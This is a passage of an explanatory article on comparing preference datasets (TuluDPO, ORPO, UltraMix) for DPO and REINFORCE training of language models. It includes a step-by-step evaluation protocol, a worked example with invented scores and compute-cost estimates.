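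Size may explain part of TuluDPO's lead. TuluDPO has about 271,000 pairs and ORPO has about 40,000, so the same number of passes would mean almost seven times as many training steps on TuluDPO. TuluDPO also contains much of UltraFeedback. The comparison therefore ranks the datasets as published but doesn't show which has the most useful pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues then scored every response with a separate reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of the datasets and with more in Code-Preference-Pairs. Some of the disagreements aren't labelling errors, because the reward model also makes mistakes and many pairs contain nearly identical responses.

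They used these scores to build UltraMix. For the first version, they kept pairs with a good prompt and a chosen response that the reward model also scored above the rejected one, then removed duplicates and pairs whose chosen response had a low score. Llama trained on the remaining 170,000 pairs barely outperformed Llama trained on TuluDPO, and did worse on coding and following exact instructions. They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning. The last 3,000 had prompts of only average quality, but the scores of all eight models still rose.

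The final version of UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and gave better average scores on all eight models. But the team chose the additions after seeing where the first version was weak, then tested the result on the same benchmarks. Some of UltraMix's lead may therefore come from fitting the mixture to those tests. All the runs used DPO, so the datasets could rank differently with another algorithm.

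### A protocol for comparing two datasets

1. Remove duplicates and benchmark questions, then draw the same number of pairs at random from each dataset, such as 20,000. If size is one dataset's main advantage, test the full version separately.
2. Start every run from the same supervised model. If the budget allows, repeat the comparison with a model from another family.
3. Use at least two algorithms that learn from the pairs in different ways, such as DPO and a reward model followed by REINFORCE. Include the one planned for the final product.
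4. Tune each combination of dataset and algorithm with the same number of trial runs, on prompts kept out of the final test.
5. Repeat the best settings with at least three random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.
6. Use tests with known answers alongside an AI judge. The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders, and the results should include a correction for length and the average length itself.
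7. Have people compare a few hundred answers from the competing policies without knowing which dataset trained which. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error is about six percentage points.
8. Train one extra policy on shuffled labels, to find out how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from the responses.

It is hard to tune the algorithms equally because they have different numbers of settings. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three for KTO's loss, while DPO's has one. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that KTO and SimPO benefit from their extra settings. Using DPO's settings for KTO would also be unfair, because KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times higher. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the search grid had 75 combinations for PPO, eight for REINFORCE and six for DPO.

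Suppose a team follows the protocol with two invented datasets of 20,000 pairs. The responses in dataset A come from one strong and one weak model, and those in dataset B come from 30 models. The scores are averages over three seeds:

| | DPO | Reward model, then REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 58 | 57 |
| Dataset B | 55 | 61 |

Dataset A scores three points higher than B with DPO but four points lower with REINFORCE. Averaging the two scores for each dataset would hide this difference, giving 57.5 for A and 58 for B. The two-model DeltaQwen pairs were likewise good for DPO but poor for training a reward model. The team should choose A if it plans to use DPO and B if it plans to use REINFORCE.

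The variation between seeds determines how far to trust the swap. If repeated runs typically differ from their average by one point, the standard error of each three-seed comparison is about 0.8 points, so gaps of three and four points are unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs typically differ from their average by three points, the standard error is about 2.4 points and the team needs more runs.

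Those 12 final runs can take a lot of computing time. For their 70-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues report 16 hours on an eight-GPU machine for DPO, 64 for REINFORCE and 8 for a Bradley-Terry reward model. At those rates, the final runs would take 528 machine-hours before any tuning. A team can do most of the comparison on a smaller model. It can then repeat the deciding runs at full size, since the datasets may rank differently with a different starting model.
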